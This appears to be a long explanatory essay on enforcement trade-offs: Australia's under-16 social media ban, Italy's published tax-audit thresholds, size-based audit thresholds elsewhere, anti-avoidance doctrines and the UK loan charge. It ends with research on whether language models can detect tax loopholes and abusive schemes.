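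The number of accounts closed is a poor guide to whether platforms are complying with the law. Platforms told eSafety they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by March. Meta reported over 750,000 removals by the end of June 2026, and iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* gives the company's figure for the first year. But one child may have several accounts, some long unused. eSafety says such figures are not enough to determine whether a platform has complied.

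### Other services and parents' awareness

Some children started using other services. The share using Pinterest, which eSafety does not treat as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using BeReal rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Reddit use also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, although the law covers it. The share using messaging services at least daily grew from 40.5% to 52.3%, and daily online gaming grew slightly. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

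The new activity may be displacement, but children used social media as often as before, so it seems to have added to their earlier use. eSafety also cautions that children's choice of platforms fluctuates anyway. Pureprofile reported that children were moving to YouTube Kids and Discord, but eSafety found hardly any change in the use of YouTube Kids.

Parents also became less aware that their children were using social media. Among children who had used it in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The change appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Children may have started to hide their use, or parents may have assumed that the law had ended it. Either way, a child who runs into trouble online is less likely to have a parent who knows enough to help.

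eSafety had anticipated a similar problem with its own complaints service. A bullied child might not ask for help if doing so could cost the child an account, so eSafety does not tell platforms when a complainant is under 16. This means giving up an easy way to find underage accounts, but using it would have punished children for reporting abuse. In January and February 2026, complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts were at about the same level as a year earlier.

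### The cost of stricter checks

Meta says it is meeting its obligations and that the main problem is inconsistency between platforms. It wants the phone's operating system or the app store to establish a user's age once and pass it to every app. Apple already offers a version of this, which lets a parent setting up a child's phone share the child's age range with apps. In November 2026, Meta said it had begun using this age information in Australia. eSafety had recommended doing so months earlier, and had criticised unnamed platforms that had not adopted it despite arguing for years that app stores should do more to check ages.

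A shared signal would spare people from proving their age to each company separately. It would also make Apple and Google responsible for much of the enforcement. The signal would be only as reliable as the information on the device, and Meta acknowledges that providing and using it are both optional for now.

Platforms can't look for children without examining adults too. Software that looks for school grades and birthday parties also reads adults' posts. Some platforms logged out every Australian user and required an outside age check before letting them back in. eSafety lists this among good practices because those platforms did not trust their own inference. An adult may therefore have to provide a face scan or bank details to keep an account that the law was never meant to restrict.

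eSafety reports some complaints from people aged 16 or over who lost access, but no sign of a widespread problem on any platform. This is weak evidence that the checks are accurate, since platforms that check few people will wrongly reject few. If a platform scanned a million adults and misjudged just 1% of them as under 16, ten thousand would need another way to prove their age. The waterfall limits this burden by reserving documents for doubtful cases, but it depends on inference good enough to pick out those cases, which many platforms still lacked in March.

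### New powers and larger penalties

By March 2026, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it hoped to decide on at least some enforcement action by mid-year. In June the government announced it would double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and strengthen eSafety's power to demand evidence. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let eSafety obtain board minutes and internal emails. *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (AdNews, 2026) adds that the power would extend to age-check companies and app stores, whose records eSafety could use to check a platform's account.

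Internal emails could show whether a company chose a weak check because nothing better was practical or because it wanted to keep its users. By October, eSafety was using new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over all five services, Wells said in an interview described in *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). eSafety had not filed the case by 20 October.

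On 25 November, Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to reduce foreseeable harms before they occur. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports maximum penalties of 5% of a company's global revenue. The American ambassador objected that such penalties, combined with vaguely defined harms, would push platforms to censor lawful speech. eSafety is investigating the opposite failure, too little enforcement, but a platform that fears a large enough fine has good reason to enforce too much.

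## Italy's published revenue thresholds for tax audits

Australian platforms cannot be sure in advance which steps a court will accept as reasonable, but from 1998 the Italian tax authority's software gave each small business a revenue figure to reach under its audit rule. Most tax authorities keep secret how they choose whom to audit, so the Italian system is a rare chance to see what an enforcer gains or loses by publishing its rule.

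### How the Sector Studies worked

Employers report wages to the tax authority, but a plumber's customers usually do not report what they pay. According to research cited in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022), Italians may conceal more than 40% of the income that no third party reports. Auditing every small business would be expensive and bring in little from each.

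Italy's Sector Studies (*Studi di Settore*) covered the self-employed and businesses with revenue of up to €5.2 million. For each line of business, analysts at SOSE, a state-owned company, used past tax declarations to fit a formula that predicted revenue from operating costs, staff, equipment, and the size and location of the premises.

Some months after a business closed its accounts for the year, the Revenue Agency released Gerico, a free program containing the formulas. The owner entered the business's details, saw its presumed revenue, and then decided what to declare. Declaring at least the presumed revenue exempted the business from audits arising from the Sector Studies, while declaring less gave the agency legal grounds to open an assessment. The agency could still audit any business for other reasons, but that risk was the same whether or not the business declared the presumed revenue.

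This was a bright-line rule with a different threshold for each business. The threshold was the business's presumed revenue, a proxy for its true revenue, which the agency could not see.

### Why declarations bunched

Di Gregorio and Paradisi obtained 26.6 million files that 4.7 million businesses and self-employed people submitted for the tax years 2007 to 2016. Each file contained the presumed and declared revenue. To estimate what people would have declared if the audit risk had been equally low everywhere, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the declarations above the threshold and extended it to lower declarations. In 2007–2010, the band from the presumed figure to 1% above it held roughly ten times as many files as the curve predicts.

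Owners are unlikely to have reached the threshold by really earning that much, because Gerico came out after the year had ended. They would have had to guess the threshold months ahead and hit it almost exactly. Bunching also didn't grow in the years after SOSE updated a formula, as it would have if owners had been learning to plan for it. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024), the latest version of the study, also found more bunching in areas with more evasion of other kinds, including areas that produced more of some 620,000 anonymous reports to a website about tax evasion. Businesses that sell to the public, whose sales are harder to trace, bunched more than those that sell to other firms.

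Many of the people who declared the presumed figure were therefore probably hiding revenue, but the threshold did not necessarily make them hide more. Suppose two businesses both declare a presumed €100,000, and both earned more. Without Gerico, one would have declared €88,000 and the other €101,000. Their files look the same, but the first has moved closer to the truth, while the second has learned how little it can safely declare and is gaming the rule.

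### Who declares more and who declares less

Di Gregorio and Paradisi model this choice as a gamble. A business that hides a euro of revenue saves the tax on it, but if an audit finds the euro, the business pays the tax plus an equal fine. If the tax rate is τ and the chance of an audit is p, the expected saving on each hidden euro is

τ(1 − 2p).

Hiding revenue also takes effort, and the effort grows faster than the amount hidden, so a business stops when hiding another euro is no longer worth it.

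The researchers estimated from the amount of bunching that owners behaved as if the audit risk were 15.6% when they reported revenue below the threshold and 10.8% when they reported revenue above it. Published audit figures imply real risks of about 10.5% and 7.1%. At the perceived risks, hiding a euro saves an expected 68.8% of the tax on it below the threshold and 78.4% above it. If the threshold were secret, owners would perceive a single risk. If that risk were halfway between the two, at 13.2%, the expected saving would be 73.6%.

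The rest of this example is invented. Suppose the effort of concealment rises so that a business hides €500 for each percentage point of that saving. It then hides €36,800 if the threshold is secret. With a published threshold, it hides €34,400 if it declares less than the presumed figure and €39,200 if it declares more. Some businesses do best by declaring exactly the presumed figure. This is worthwhile as long as they can still hide at least about €20,400, the amount at which the lower audit risk just makes up for hiding less. Here are four businesses, each with a presumed revenue of €100,000:

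| True revenue | Declared if the threshold is secret | Declared if it is published | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €110,000 | €73,200 | €75,600 | +€2,400 |
| €125,000 | €88,200 | €100,000 | +€11,800 |
| €138,000 | €101,200 | €100,000 | −€1,200 |
| €160,000 | €123,200 | €120,800 | −€2,400 |

Publishing the threshold raises total declarations if there are enough businesses like the second one. The most successful business in the table gains from publication because it learns that it is unlikely to be audited, so it hides more.

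Everyone in the model hides something, because hiding the first euro costs nothing. The model therefore leaves out honest owners who have a bad year. A café that usually earns €100,000 might take only €90,000 because of roadworks outside. Gerico uses the café's size, staff and location, so its presumed revenue may still be €100,000. The owner can declare the true €90,000 and accept a higher risk of an audit, or declare an extra €10,000 that the café never earned and pay tax on it.

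Di Gregorio and Paradisi assume that nobody over-reports, citing earlier research that found the practice rare in Italy. If they are right, honest owners below the line mostly accepted the extra risk. At actual audit rates, that meant about one additional audit a year for every thirty such businesses. An audit that finds nothing still takes up an honest owner's time and causes worry. The researchers estimate that the average welfare cost of disclosure was close to zero, but this average offsets the losses of taxpayers whose risk rose with the relief of those whose risk fell, so it is a poor guide to the effect on the café.

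### The effect on declared revenue and profit

Nobody has observed Italy with the same thresholds kept secret, so Di Gregorio and Paradisi estimated what would have happened. They divided people who pay personal income tax into 300 groups by region, sector and size of business. For each group, they estimated the perceived audit risks and costs of evasion that best reproduced the bunching, then calculated what the group would have declared under a uniform risk.

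Disclosure raised average declared revenue by 7.7% compared with a uniform audit risk at the lower level, and by 6.3% compared with a uniform risk at the higher level, which is the harder test. Some people declared less because of disclosure, but even in the harder test this offset less than a fifth of the gain. The researchers calculate that each euro spent on running the system brought in about €64 of tax.

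These percentages depend on the model, and the 2024 version of the study leaves them out. That version relies on a reform that began in 2011, when the government started adding sectors, a few at a time, to a "reward regime". A business in one of these sectors that declared at least its presumed revenue, and whose accounts passed several other checks, became exempt from additional types of audit, and the agency had one year less to reopen its return. The government encouraged the agency to look harder at everyone else.

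Di Gregorio and colleagues compared sectors that had joined with those that had not yet joined. Declared revenue was 2.4% higher in the first year after a sector joined and 20.4% higher by the sixth. Reported gross profits, on which most of the tax depends, were on average 16.2% higher over the six years. As the model predicts, businesses moved towards the threshold from both sides, so some declared less relative to their presumed revenue even as the total rose.

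The reform made an already public threshold matter more, rather than publishing a secret one. Di Gregorio and colleagues use a mathematical argument to connect the two. As the gap in audit risk at the threshold widens, each further increase raises declarations by less than the one before. So if widening an existing gap still raises declarations, creating that gap must have raised them too. The argument assumes, among other things, that the sector gets few audits and that any rise in audit risk below the threshold is not too large compared with the fall above it.

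Some of the 16.2% may come from the threat of closer attention to everyone else, since the reform introduced the threat and the reward together. The comparison also covers only businesses that filed every year for a decade, which tended to be larger and more compliant than the rest. There is good evidence that declarations can rise under a published threshold and fairly good evidence that the threshold helped cause the rise, but the size of its effect is less certain.

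Starting with the 2018 tax year, Italy replaced the Sector Studies with reliability indices, which score each business from 1 to 10. Businesses with high scores get lighter checks, which extends the logic of the reward regime.

### Higher revenue and higher costs

Businesses mainly pay tax on profit, so an owner who declares more revenue can avoid paying more tax by declaring higher costs as well. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority wrote to firms whose declared revenue did not match what it knew from other sources. Most firms did not respond. Those that did raised their declared revenue, and when the letter gave the authority's estimate, they matched it. But they also typically raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, which added only 4 cents to their taxable profit.

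Some of those costs may have been real, since a firm that hides a sale may also leave out the cost of making it. But the close match suggests that many firms decided how much tax they were willing to pay and then reported costs to fit. The authority had good information about revenue and much less about costs, so firms shifted their misreporting to costs.

Costs rose in Italy too, but profits still rose. By the sixth year of the reward regime, costs were 20.7% higher than in sectors that had not yet joined it. One likely reason profits rose anyway is that Gerico used declared costs to predict revenue, so an owner who invented costs would also raise the business's threshold. Di Gregorio and Paradisi suggest that this limits how far people can offset higher revenue with false costs. The design is a practical version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's advice about grading, that faking several measures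 is harder when faking one makes another look worse.

### Thresholds that reward looking small

In Italy, declaring more revenue lowered the risk of an audit. Many countries do the opposite and reserve their closest scrutiny for large firms. In Spain, a special unit with more auditors per taxpayer monitors firms that report over €6 million in annual revenue. Firms above and below that threshold face the same tax rates and reporting rules.

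Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, examined Spanish company accounts from 1995 to 2007 and found that firms bunched just below €6 million in reported revenue. Reported revenue fell by an average of about €94,000 across firms near the threshold. The firms that moved below it reported between €276,000 and €520,000 less than they otherwise would have.

A firm can get below a revenue threshold by selling less or by hiding sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked for signs of each in firms' reported spending. Relative to their revenue, firms just under the threshold reported spending more on materials and less on wages than firms just over it. If they had only produced less, both ratios should have moved in the same direction. Overstating materials reduces profit tax and value-added tax, and understating wages reduces payroll tax, so the pattern points to false reporting.

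In Spain, bunching was strongest among manufacturers and wholesalers, whose sales to other businesses leave records on both sides. These firms had more to fear from the special unit, because auditors with enough time could check their figures against those of their customers. Italy showed the reverse pattern. Shopkeepers there could easily adjust their declarations because customers left few records.

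American corporations also responded to a size threshold, though their response is harder to call cheating. DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025), in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, studied this response using confidential records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Since 2002, a special IRS division has handled corporations with at least $10 million in assets. At first, corporations did not bunch just below that line. In 2004 the gap in audit rates between corporations just above and just below it jumped to 17 percentage points, and bunching began. Over the next two years, corporations near the threshold reported about $500,000 less in assets than they would have otherwise. When the gap shrank in 2009 and 2010, the bunching disappeared.

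From 2004, corporations above the same threshold also had to file a new form explaining differences between the profits in their accounts and those on their tax returns, which could also explain the bunching. DeBacker and colleagues checked this against S corporations, which pass their profits on to their owners for taxation. S corporations had to file the form from 2006, but their audit rates were low on both sides of the threshold. They showed no clear bunching when the requirement began, so the audits are the better explanation.

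The corporations that stayed below $10 million do not appear to have used their lower audit risk to pay less tax. Their effective tax rates were similar to those of corporations just above the threshold. Their return on reported assets was also normal, but it should have been unusually high if they had hidden assets while still reporting the profits from them. DeBacker and colleagues think it most likely that these corporations really did acquire fewer assets. Even a corporation with nothing to hide has a reason to avoid an audit, which at this size takes an IRS agent about 67 hours and probably takes the corporation's own staff at least as long.

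This is an indirect form of overreach, because the corporations apparently gave up investment to avoid IRS scrutiny even though the IRS had not accused them of anything. Corporations below the threshold in 2003 had on average almost $1 million less in assets in 2004–2010 than similar S corporations, after adjusting for how larger corporations of both types had grown.

### How a threshold slows growth

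A firm that limits its growth one year starts the next year smaller, so the loss can accumulate. Suppose one in ten small firms becomes large each year and one in ten large firms becomes small. In the long run, half of all firms will be large. If a threshold discourages one in five of the small firms that would have grown, the share of large firms gradually settles at 44%, even though the threshold affects only 2% of small firms each year.

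*Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) applies this reasoning to a payroll tax in Finland. From 1973 to 2009, firms that wrote off more than €50,500 a year for wear on their equipment and buildings generally paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that line. The paper estimates that the threshold left 18% fewer firms above it than there would have been otherwise. The shortage extended to firms with write-offs more than eight times the cutoff. Among firms the policy affected, employment, capital and value added were about 10% lower.

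An ordinary before-and-after comparison of firms above and below the line finds almost no effect. It treats every firm below the line as unaffected, even those that stayed there because of the tax. Counting only the firms clustered just under a threshold is a related mistake, because it misses the larger firms that never came to exist.

Crossing the Finnish threshold made a tax certain, while crossing an audit threshold changes only the risk of an audit, so the 10% figure does not carry over directly. The American results suggest that audits can have the same kind of effect, since the gap between small C corporations (the ordinary type) and S corporations kept widening for most of the period. Italy's thresholds probably did less harm to growth, because Gerico recalculated each business's figure every year from its own staff, costs and premises, so there was no fixed size at which scrutiny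 suddenly increased.

### Whether audit rules should be secret

Di Gregorio and Paradisi call it "folk wisdom" among tax authorities that secrecy discourages evasion by people who are hard to monitor. This is partly true. In Italy, people who learned that they were at low risk declared less than they might have, and Spanish firms could aim for just under €6 million only because they knew about the threshold.

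But secrecy works only if the hidden risk is large enough to worry people. Di Gregorio and Paradisi apply to audits a general argument made by the economist Edward Lazear. Suppose police can watch one road in ten, and drivers slow down only when the chance of being watched is at least one in five. If the police keep their locations secret, the chance is one in ten everywhere and nobody slows down. If they announce the locations, drivers slow down on those roads. If they had enough officers to watch three roads in ten, secrecy would work better, because drivers would slow down everywhere. Small-business taxation resembles the case with fewer police, since there are many taxpayers and few auditors.

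The American case also shows that people can discover an unannounced rule. The IRS did not publicise the jump in audit rates at $10 million, and current staff told DeBacker and colleagues they were unsure why it had happened. But corporations still reacted within two years. They may have learned of it from the IRS's own annual statistics, which list audit rates by size of corporation, with $10 million as one of the dividing lines. In an earlier survey, many managers said they used such past figures to judge how strict enforcement was.

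In 2002 and 2003, corporations did not bunch at the threshold, even though audit rates on either side already differed by 7.5 percentage points. Either they did not notice the difference or they did not care. Secrecy may therefore hide a modest difference in risk, at least for a while. But it favours insiders, as Kleinberg and Raghavan warned, whereas Gerico gave every owner the same information for free.

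Spain's rule makes it safer for firms to look small, and no longer publishing the €6 million figure would not fix that. Firms that the special unit monitors would know the figure from their dealings with the auditors, and others could ask them. A published rule is most useful when the easiest way to avoid scrutiny is to do more of what the rule is meant to encourage. Italy's rule met that condition for businesses that would otherwise have declared less than the presumed figure, but not for those that would have declared more.

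The letters in Ecuador suggest that openness should have a limit, because a firm that learned exactly how much revenue the authority knew about could admit to that amount and nothing else. An enforcer can publish the rule it applies to everyone and still withhold what it knows about a particular case, at least until the person has answered. It can also make its inspections hard to predict, as enforcers in Chile have tried.

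## Tax avoidance schemes and laws that look to purpose

The Italian shopkeepers who declared too little revenue gave the tax authority false figures. People who use a tax avoidance scheme may be able to report each step accurately, because the scheme relies on the statute's wording to produce a result that lawmakers never wanted. Better records do little to prevent this, so courts and lawmakers have turned to tests based on more than the statute's wording.

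### Pay in the form of a loan

A loan is not income, because the borrower has to pay it back. British promoters (firms that devise and sell avoidance schemes) built an industry on that rule. *Independent Loan Charge Review 2025* (McCann, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. A worker joined an "umbrella" company, which hired the worker out to a client and collected the client's payments. The company took a fee, paid the worker about the minimum wage and passed on the rest as a "loan", usually through a trust. Workers generally understood that nobody would ask for the money back. Promoters avoided putting this in writing because, as one respondent told McCann, "theoretically it had to be repayable otherwise it was not a loan".

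The following example uses invented, simplified tax rates. A client pays £50,000 a year for someone's work. Income tax and National Insurance combined are zero on the first £10,000 of income, 30% on the next £40,000 and 45% on anything more. The promoter charges 15%, at the low end of the typical range McCann found.

| | Paid as salary | Paid mostly as a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter's fee | £0 | £7,500 |
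| Wages | £50,000 | £15,000 |
| "Loan" | £0 | £27,500 |
| Tax | £12,000 | £1,500 |
| Worker keeps | £38,000 | £41,000 |

The state loses £10,500, of which the promoter gets £7,500 and the worker £3,000. If the tax authority later taxes the loan as pay, the worker owes another £8,250 and ends up £5,250 worse off than on an ordinary salary, because the promoter keeps the fee.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, struggled to stop this. In 2002 it lost a case against a company called Dextra, whose employees had received loans from a trust. The tax commissioners accepted that the loans were genuine because the trustees did not have to follow the company's wishes. In 2010 the government announced a law to tax loans from trusts and other third parties. Promoters then claimed that the employer was now making the loan, and the number of users dipped briefly before rising again.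 In 2017 the UK Supreme Court finally ruled, in a case about Rangers football club, that money paid into such a trust was earnings.

### What the statute intended

American courts had faced the same problem much earlier. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in a second company, and she wanted to sell those shares for her own profit. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. But the tax code let shareholders receive stock tax-free in a "reorganization", which it defined as a transfer of assets to another corporation under the same control.

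Gregory therefore created a new corporation on 18 September 1928. Three days later her company moved the shares into it, and on 24 September she dissolved it and took the shares. She sold them for $133,333 and reported a capital gain of $76,008, after deducting part of the cost of her original investment.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court accepted that Gregory had followed the terms of the statute's definition of "reorganization", but ruled against her anyway. People may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax, so the Court did not hold her motive against her. It asked whether what she had done, "apart from the tax motive, was the thing which the statute intended". The Court read "reorganization" to mean the reorganization of a business. The new corporation had no business and lasted six days, so Gregory had in substance received a dividend.

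### The American economic substance test

Lower courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Failing either test brings a 20% penalty, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026, *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*), and good faith is generally no defence.

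Without a penalty, a taxpayer would risk almost nothing by trying a bad scheme, because losing would only mean paying the tax already owed. With a 40% penalty, and ignoring fees and interest, a scheme still saves money on average unless there is more than a 71% chance that the IRS both finds it and wins. With a 20% penalty, the threshold is 83%.

In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the doctrine to a plan by a telecommunications group. Liberty Global had found a mismatch in the 2017 tax reform. Some taxes on foreign subsidiaries applied only if the subsidiary had an American shareholder on the last day of the tax year. The group's four-step plan, called Project Soy, went through sixteen versions. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian subsidiary, and in the fourth the group sold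 its interest in the subsidiary to its own British parent. The tax code treats the gain on such a sale as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's earnings, and allows a deduction for such dividends. The paper earnings would so have cancelled the tax on a gain of $2.4 billion.

The government did not dispute that each step followed the code. The court first had to decide what counted as the transaction. It treated all four steps as one because the group had carried them out within four days and admitted that it would probably not have taken the first three without the fourth. If courts judged each step alone, advisers could protect any scheme by building it from ordinary transactions. The court then held that the doctrine was relevant because Liberty Global was seeking a benefit that Congress had not intended.

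The two statutory tests were easy to apply because Liberty Global had conceded that the first three steps failed both. The court disregarded those steps, which left the gain taxable, and the company lost its claim to a refund of almost $110 million. The general doctrine succeeded after the Treasury's earlier attempt to close the gap with a specific regulation had failed. The trial court had struck down that regulation because the Treasury had not consulted the public first.

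### The British rule against abusive arrangements

The UK's general anti-abuse rule took effect on 17 July 2013. A tribunal applying it first asks whether a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. If so, it asks whether the arrangement was abusive, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the relevant tax provisions. To decide this, the tribunal considers circumstances such as the policy behind those provisions and whether the steps were contrived.

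Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if an informed person could reasonably disagree, so the rule applies only to clear cases.

Tax Journal (2017) reports that HMRC must also get an advisory panel's opinion before making final adjustments under the rule. The opinion is not binding, but a tribunal must take it into account, according to Ross Martin, a British tax information service. *Dirty dozen*, by the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, calls the panel independent, although HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* states that HMRC's commissioners appoint its members.

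In October 2018 the panel considered schemes very similar to the worked example. An employer paid the minimum wage, lent the worker most of the rest, and transferred the right to repayment to a retirement scheme. HMRC argued that nobody could reasonably expect the worker to repay. Ross Martin reports that the panel found the planning unreasonable.

HMRC has used the rule sparingly. The panel published its first opinion in August 2017, four years after the rule took effect. It had issued twelve by 2019, all in HMRC's favour, according to Ross Martin. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying employees. These counts understate the rule's reach, because one opinion can settle many people's equivalent arrangements and HMRC publishes only the opinions it can anonymise.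 They also leave out any schemes that advisers dropped for fear of the rule.

HMRC's data on disguised pay show little sign that the rule ended the mass market. Loan schemes continued to spread after 2013, and HMRC estimates that nearly every promoter of disguised pay since 2014 has ignored the legal duty to report schemes to it. McCann found that many newer schemes have no credible legal basis and that some are close to outright scams. A purpose test adds little against such schemes because their sellers no longer try to satisfy even the wording of the law.

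### The loan charge

Large accounting firms sold the early trust schemes to companies, mostly as a way of paying bonuses to senior staff. From about 2005 a new group of promoters, often based abroad, sold loan schemes to contractors as a way of receiving ordinary pay. The schemes eventually reached fairly low-paid workers in the National Health Service and social care. Recruitment agencies had referred some of these workers to umbrella companies. Accountants and existing users could earn fees for bringing in new users.

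Promoters described the schemes as low-risk and cited barristers' opinions. Those who reported a scheme to HMRC received a reference number, which they presented as a sign of approval. In 2012 HMRC mistakenly told one promoter by letter that his scheme did not need reporting, and he used the letter in his marketing. HMRC admitted the mistake to one of the scheme's users eight years later.

The government announced the loan charge in 2016, and Parliament enacted it in 2017. It covered loans made since 1999 and treated any amount still outstanding on 5 April 2019 as income of a single tax year. Suppose the worker in the example had used the scheme for four years, gaining £12,000 from it, and earned £50,000 in an ordinary job in 2018–19. The charge would add £110,000 of loans to that year's income and tax the loans at 45%. The worker would owe £49,500 on them, compared with £33,000 if each loan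 were taxed in its own year.

The charge also reached years that HMRC could normally no longer reopen. McCann compares two people who avoided the same amount of tax in 2011, one through a loan scheme and the other by different means. If HMRC had not opened an enquiry, time limits still protected the second person but not the first. After an earlier review in 2019, the government limited the charge to loans made since 2010.

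HMRC had hoped that most people would settle before the charge took effect, but its settlement terms took little account of what they could afford. By the time of McCann's review, about 32,000 of the roughly 45,000 people in scope had not resolved their cases, and they owed about £1.7 billion. The median debt was £21,000. Only about 800 people had reached a settlement covering the charge since it took effect in 2019, while HMRC was spending £31 million a year enforcing it. McCann reports that ten people had taken their own lives at least partly because of the stress the charge caused.

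Nearly all of these people had paid less tax than the law required, so they were not innocent in the way that a person misidentified by a face scan is. McCann holds them partly responsible. The charge overreached in its size and in who had to pay it. Promoters had kept much of the tax saving, but the charge fell on the workers, many of whom had probably been mis-sold the schemes. McCann also blames HMRC for bringing hardly any contractor schemes to court, which let promoters claim that nobody had successfully challenged them.

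The charge was a response to avoidance, but instead of a purpose test it used a bright-line test of whether a loan was outstanding on a certain day. It applied regardless of what the worker had known or been told, or whether the worker had acted reasonably.

McCann proposed much easier terms for settling but did not recommend repealing the charge. In November 2025 the government accepted eight of his nine recommendations, rejecting a ten-year limit on payment plans. HM Treasury's *Government response to the Loan Charge Review 2025* (2025) explains that HMRC will tax each loan in the year the worker received it, drop interest on late payment, and make an allowance for promoters' fees. The government will also write off the first £5,000 of each person's debt and cap the total reduction at £70,000. It estimated that most people's debts could fall by at least half and that 30% of people could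 owe nothing.

The new terms cover only people who had not yet settled and paid. LITRG (2026), a tax charity's group for people on low incomes, asked the government to extend the terms to people who had already done so. Otherwise, people who paid under pressure get a worse deal than those who delayed settling. Ross Martin reports that HMRC plans to contact everyone in scope by the end of the 2027–28 tax year.

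### Who bears the uncertainty

Critics of purpose tests object that people cannot know what is lawful if obeying the words of a statute is not enough. Dissenting in *Liberty Global*, Judge Eid wrote that the majority had given the government a "blank check" to attack any transaction it dislikes. In her view, a court must first decide whether the doctrine is relevant by looking at how earlier courts used it, because otherwise the word "relevant" in the statute would have no effect. The Tax Court also held in November 2025 that courts must decide relevance separately. In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global*, though three judges voted to rehear it.

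The disagreement matters because the IRS began using the doctrine more widely in 2022. In a pending case, *Harty v. Commissioner*, it has asked for the 40% penalty against a taxpayer who used the code's default method for spreading the tax on a sale paid in instalments. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, argues in a brief that the doctrine is not relevant to a choice among options the code allows, and that fair notice requires clear limits. The IRS argues that the arrangement delayed the tax without delaying the money. But if courts drew the limits badly, owners would have to justify ordinary choices about how to sell a business.

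David Weisbach, an American tax scholar, replies that the uncertainty falls mostly on people who try to get as close as they can to the edge of the law. Someone who would make the same deal without the tax benefit has little to fear from a test that ignores the benefit. In a 2010 report quoted by the Tenth Circuit, a committee of the House of Representatives added that a system made only of rules cannot account for every transaction someone might devise. Lawmakers can also keep the rules shorter if a general test covers the unusual cases.

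Liberty Global fits Weisbach's argument well. Before it completed Project Soy, its executives knew that the Treasury planned to close the gap and could do so retroactively. They took the risk with expert advice, and the company could afford to lose.

Weisbach's reply fits the loan scheme workers badly. Many did not know they were close to the legal line, and McCann found that many left their schemes at what they saw as the first sign of trouble. Some had joined to escape uncertainty. A law from 2000, known as IR35, had left contractors unsure when they would owe tax as employees, and promoters sold loan schemes as the safe alternative. Weisbach's reply is therefore more convincing for taxpayers with independent advice than for those whose only adviser is the person selling the scheme. An early warning would help people without independent advice more than a sharper legal test would. McCann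 recommended requiring promoters to give every customer a certificate stating plainly that the scheme is tax avoidance, and the government agreed.

The British rule addresses the objection by covering only arrangements that nobody could reasonably defend, and by having a panel review HMRC's cases against taxpayers. This gives more certainty than the American test but leaves less blatant schemes to other laws.

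### Searching statutes for loopholes

Governments could avoid some of these disputes by finding loopholes before promoters do, but drafting conditions make this hard. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) cites interviews in which American government lawyers described time pressure, layers of old wording and little chance of correcting mistakes later. The paper's own method uses a language model to translate tax law into formal logic and a conventional program to search the result for contradictions.

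In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) simulate taxpayers. They turn part of the law into code, let software agents try the moves it permits, and treat unusually profitable sequences of moves as possible loopholes. Their prototype exposed a tax loophole in a case study. The main obstacle was translating the law into code, which even larger language models did not do well enough. A mistranslation can create a loophole that exists only in the code or hide a real one.

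Language models can also work directly from the legal text. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) collects 36 known American schemes, most of them from a public IRS list, each with the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. Tax experts spent at least nine hours on each. They also wrote a second version of every scheme with one step changed so that it could not work.

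The researchers asked three reasoning models whether each scheme was at least viable, meaning that the taxpayer would have a reasonable legal basis for trying it. The models approved nearly all the real schemes, but also many of the broken ones.

| Model | Real schemes judged viable | Broken schemes judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |

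When asked whether the broken schemes were correct in law, the models rejected all of them. The researchers had rewritten the broken versions until the models rejected them, so the result is less impressive.

Two older models then had to invent schemes given only the law, the situation and the goal. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new, since the researchers found no trace of it in court decisions or IRS documents. It used an investment fund to give the taxpayer most of a loss while other investors took most of the matching gain. When newer models graded a sample of the invented schemes, their grades agreed poorly with the expert's, so a tax authority using such a system would still need expensive experts to identify the schemes that work.

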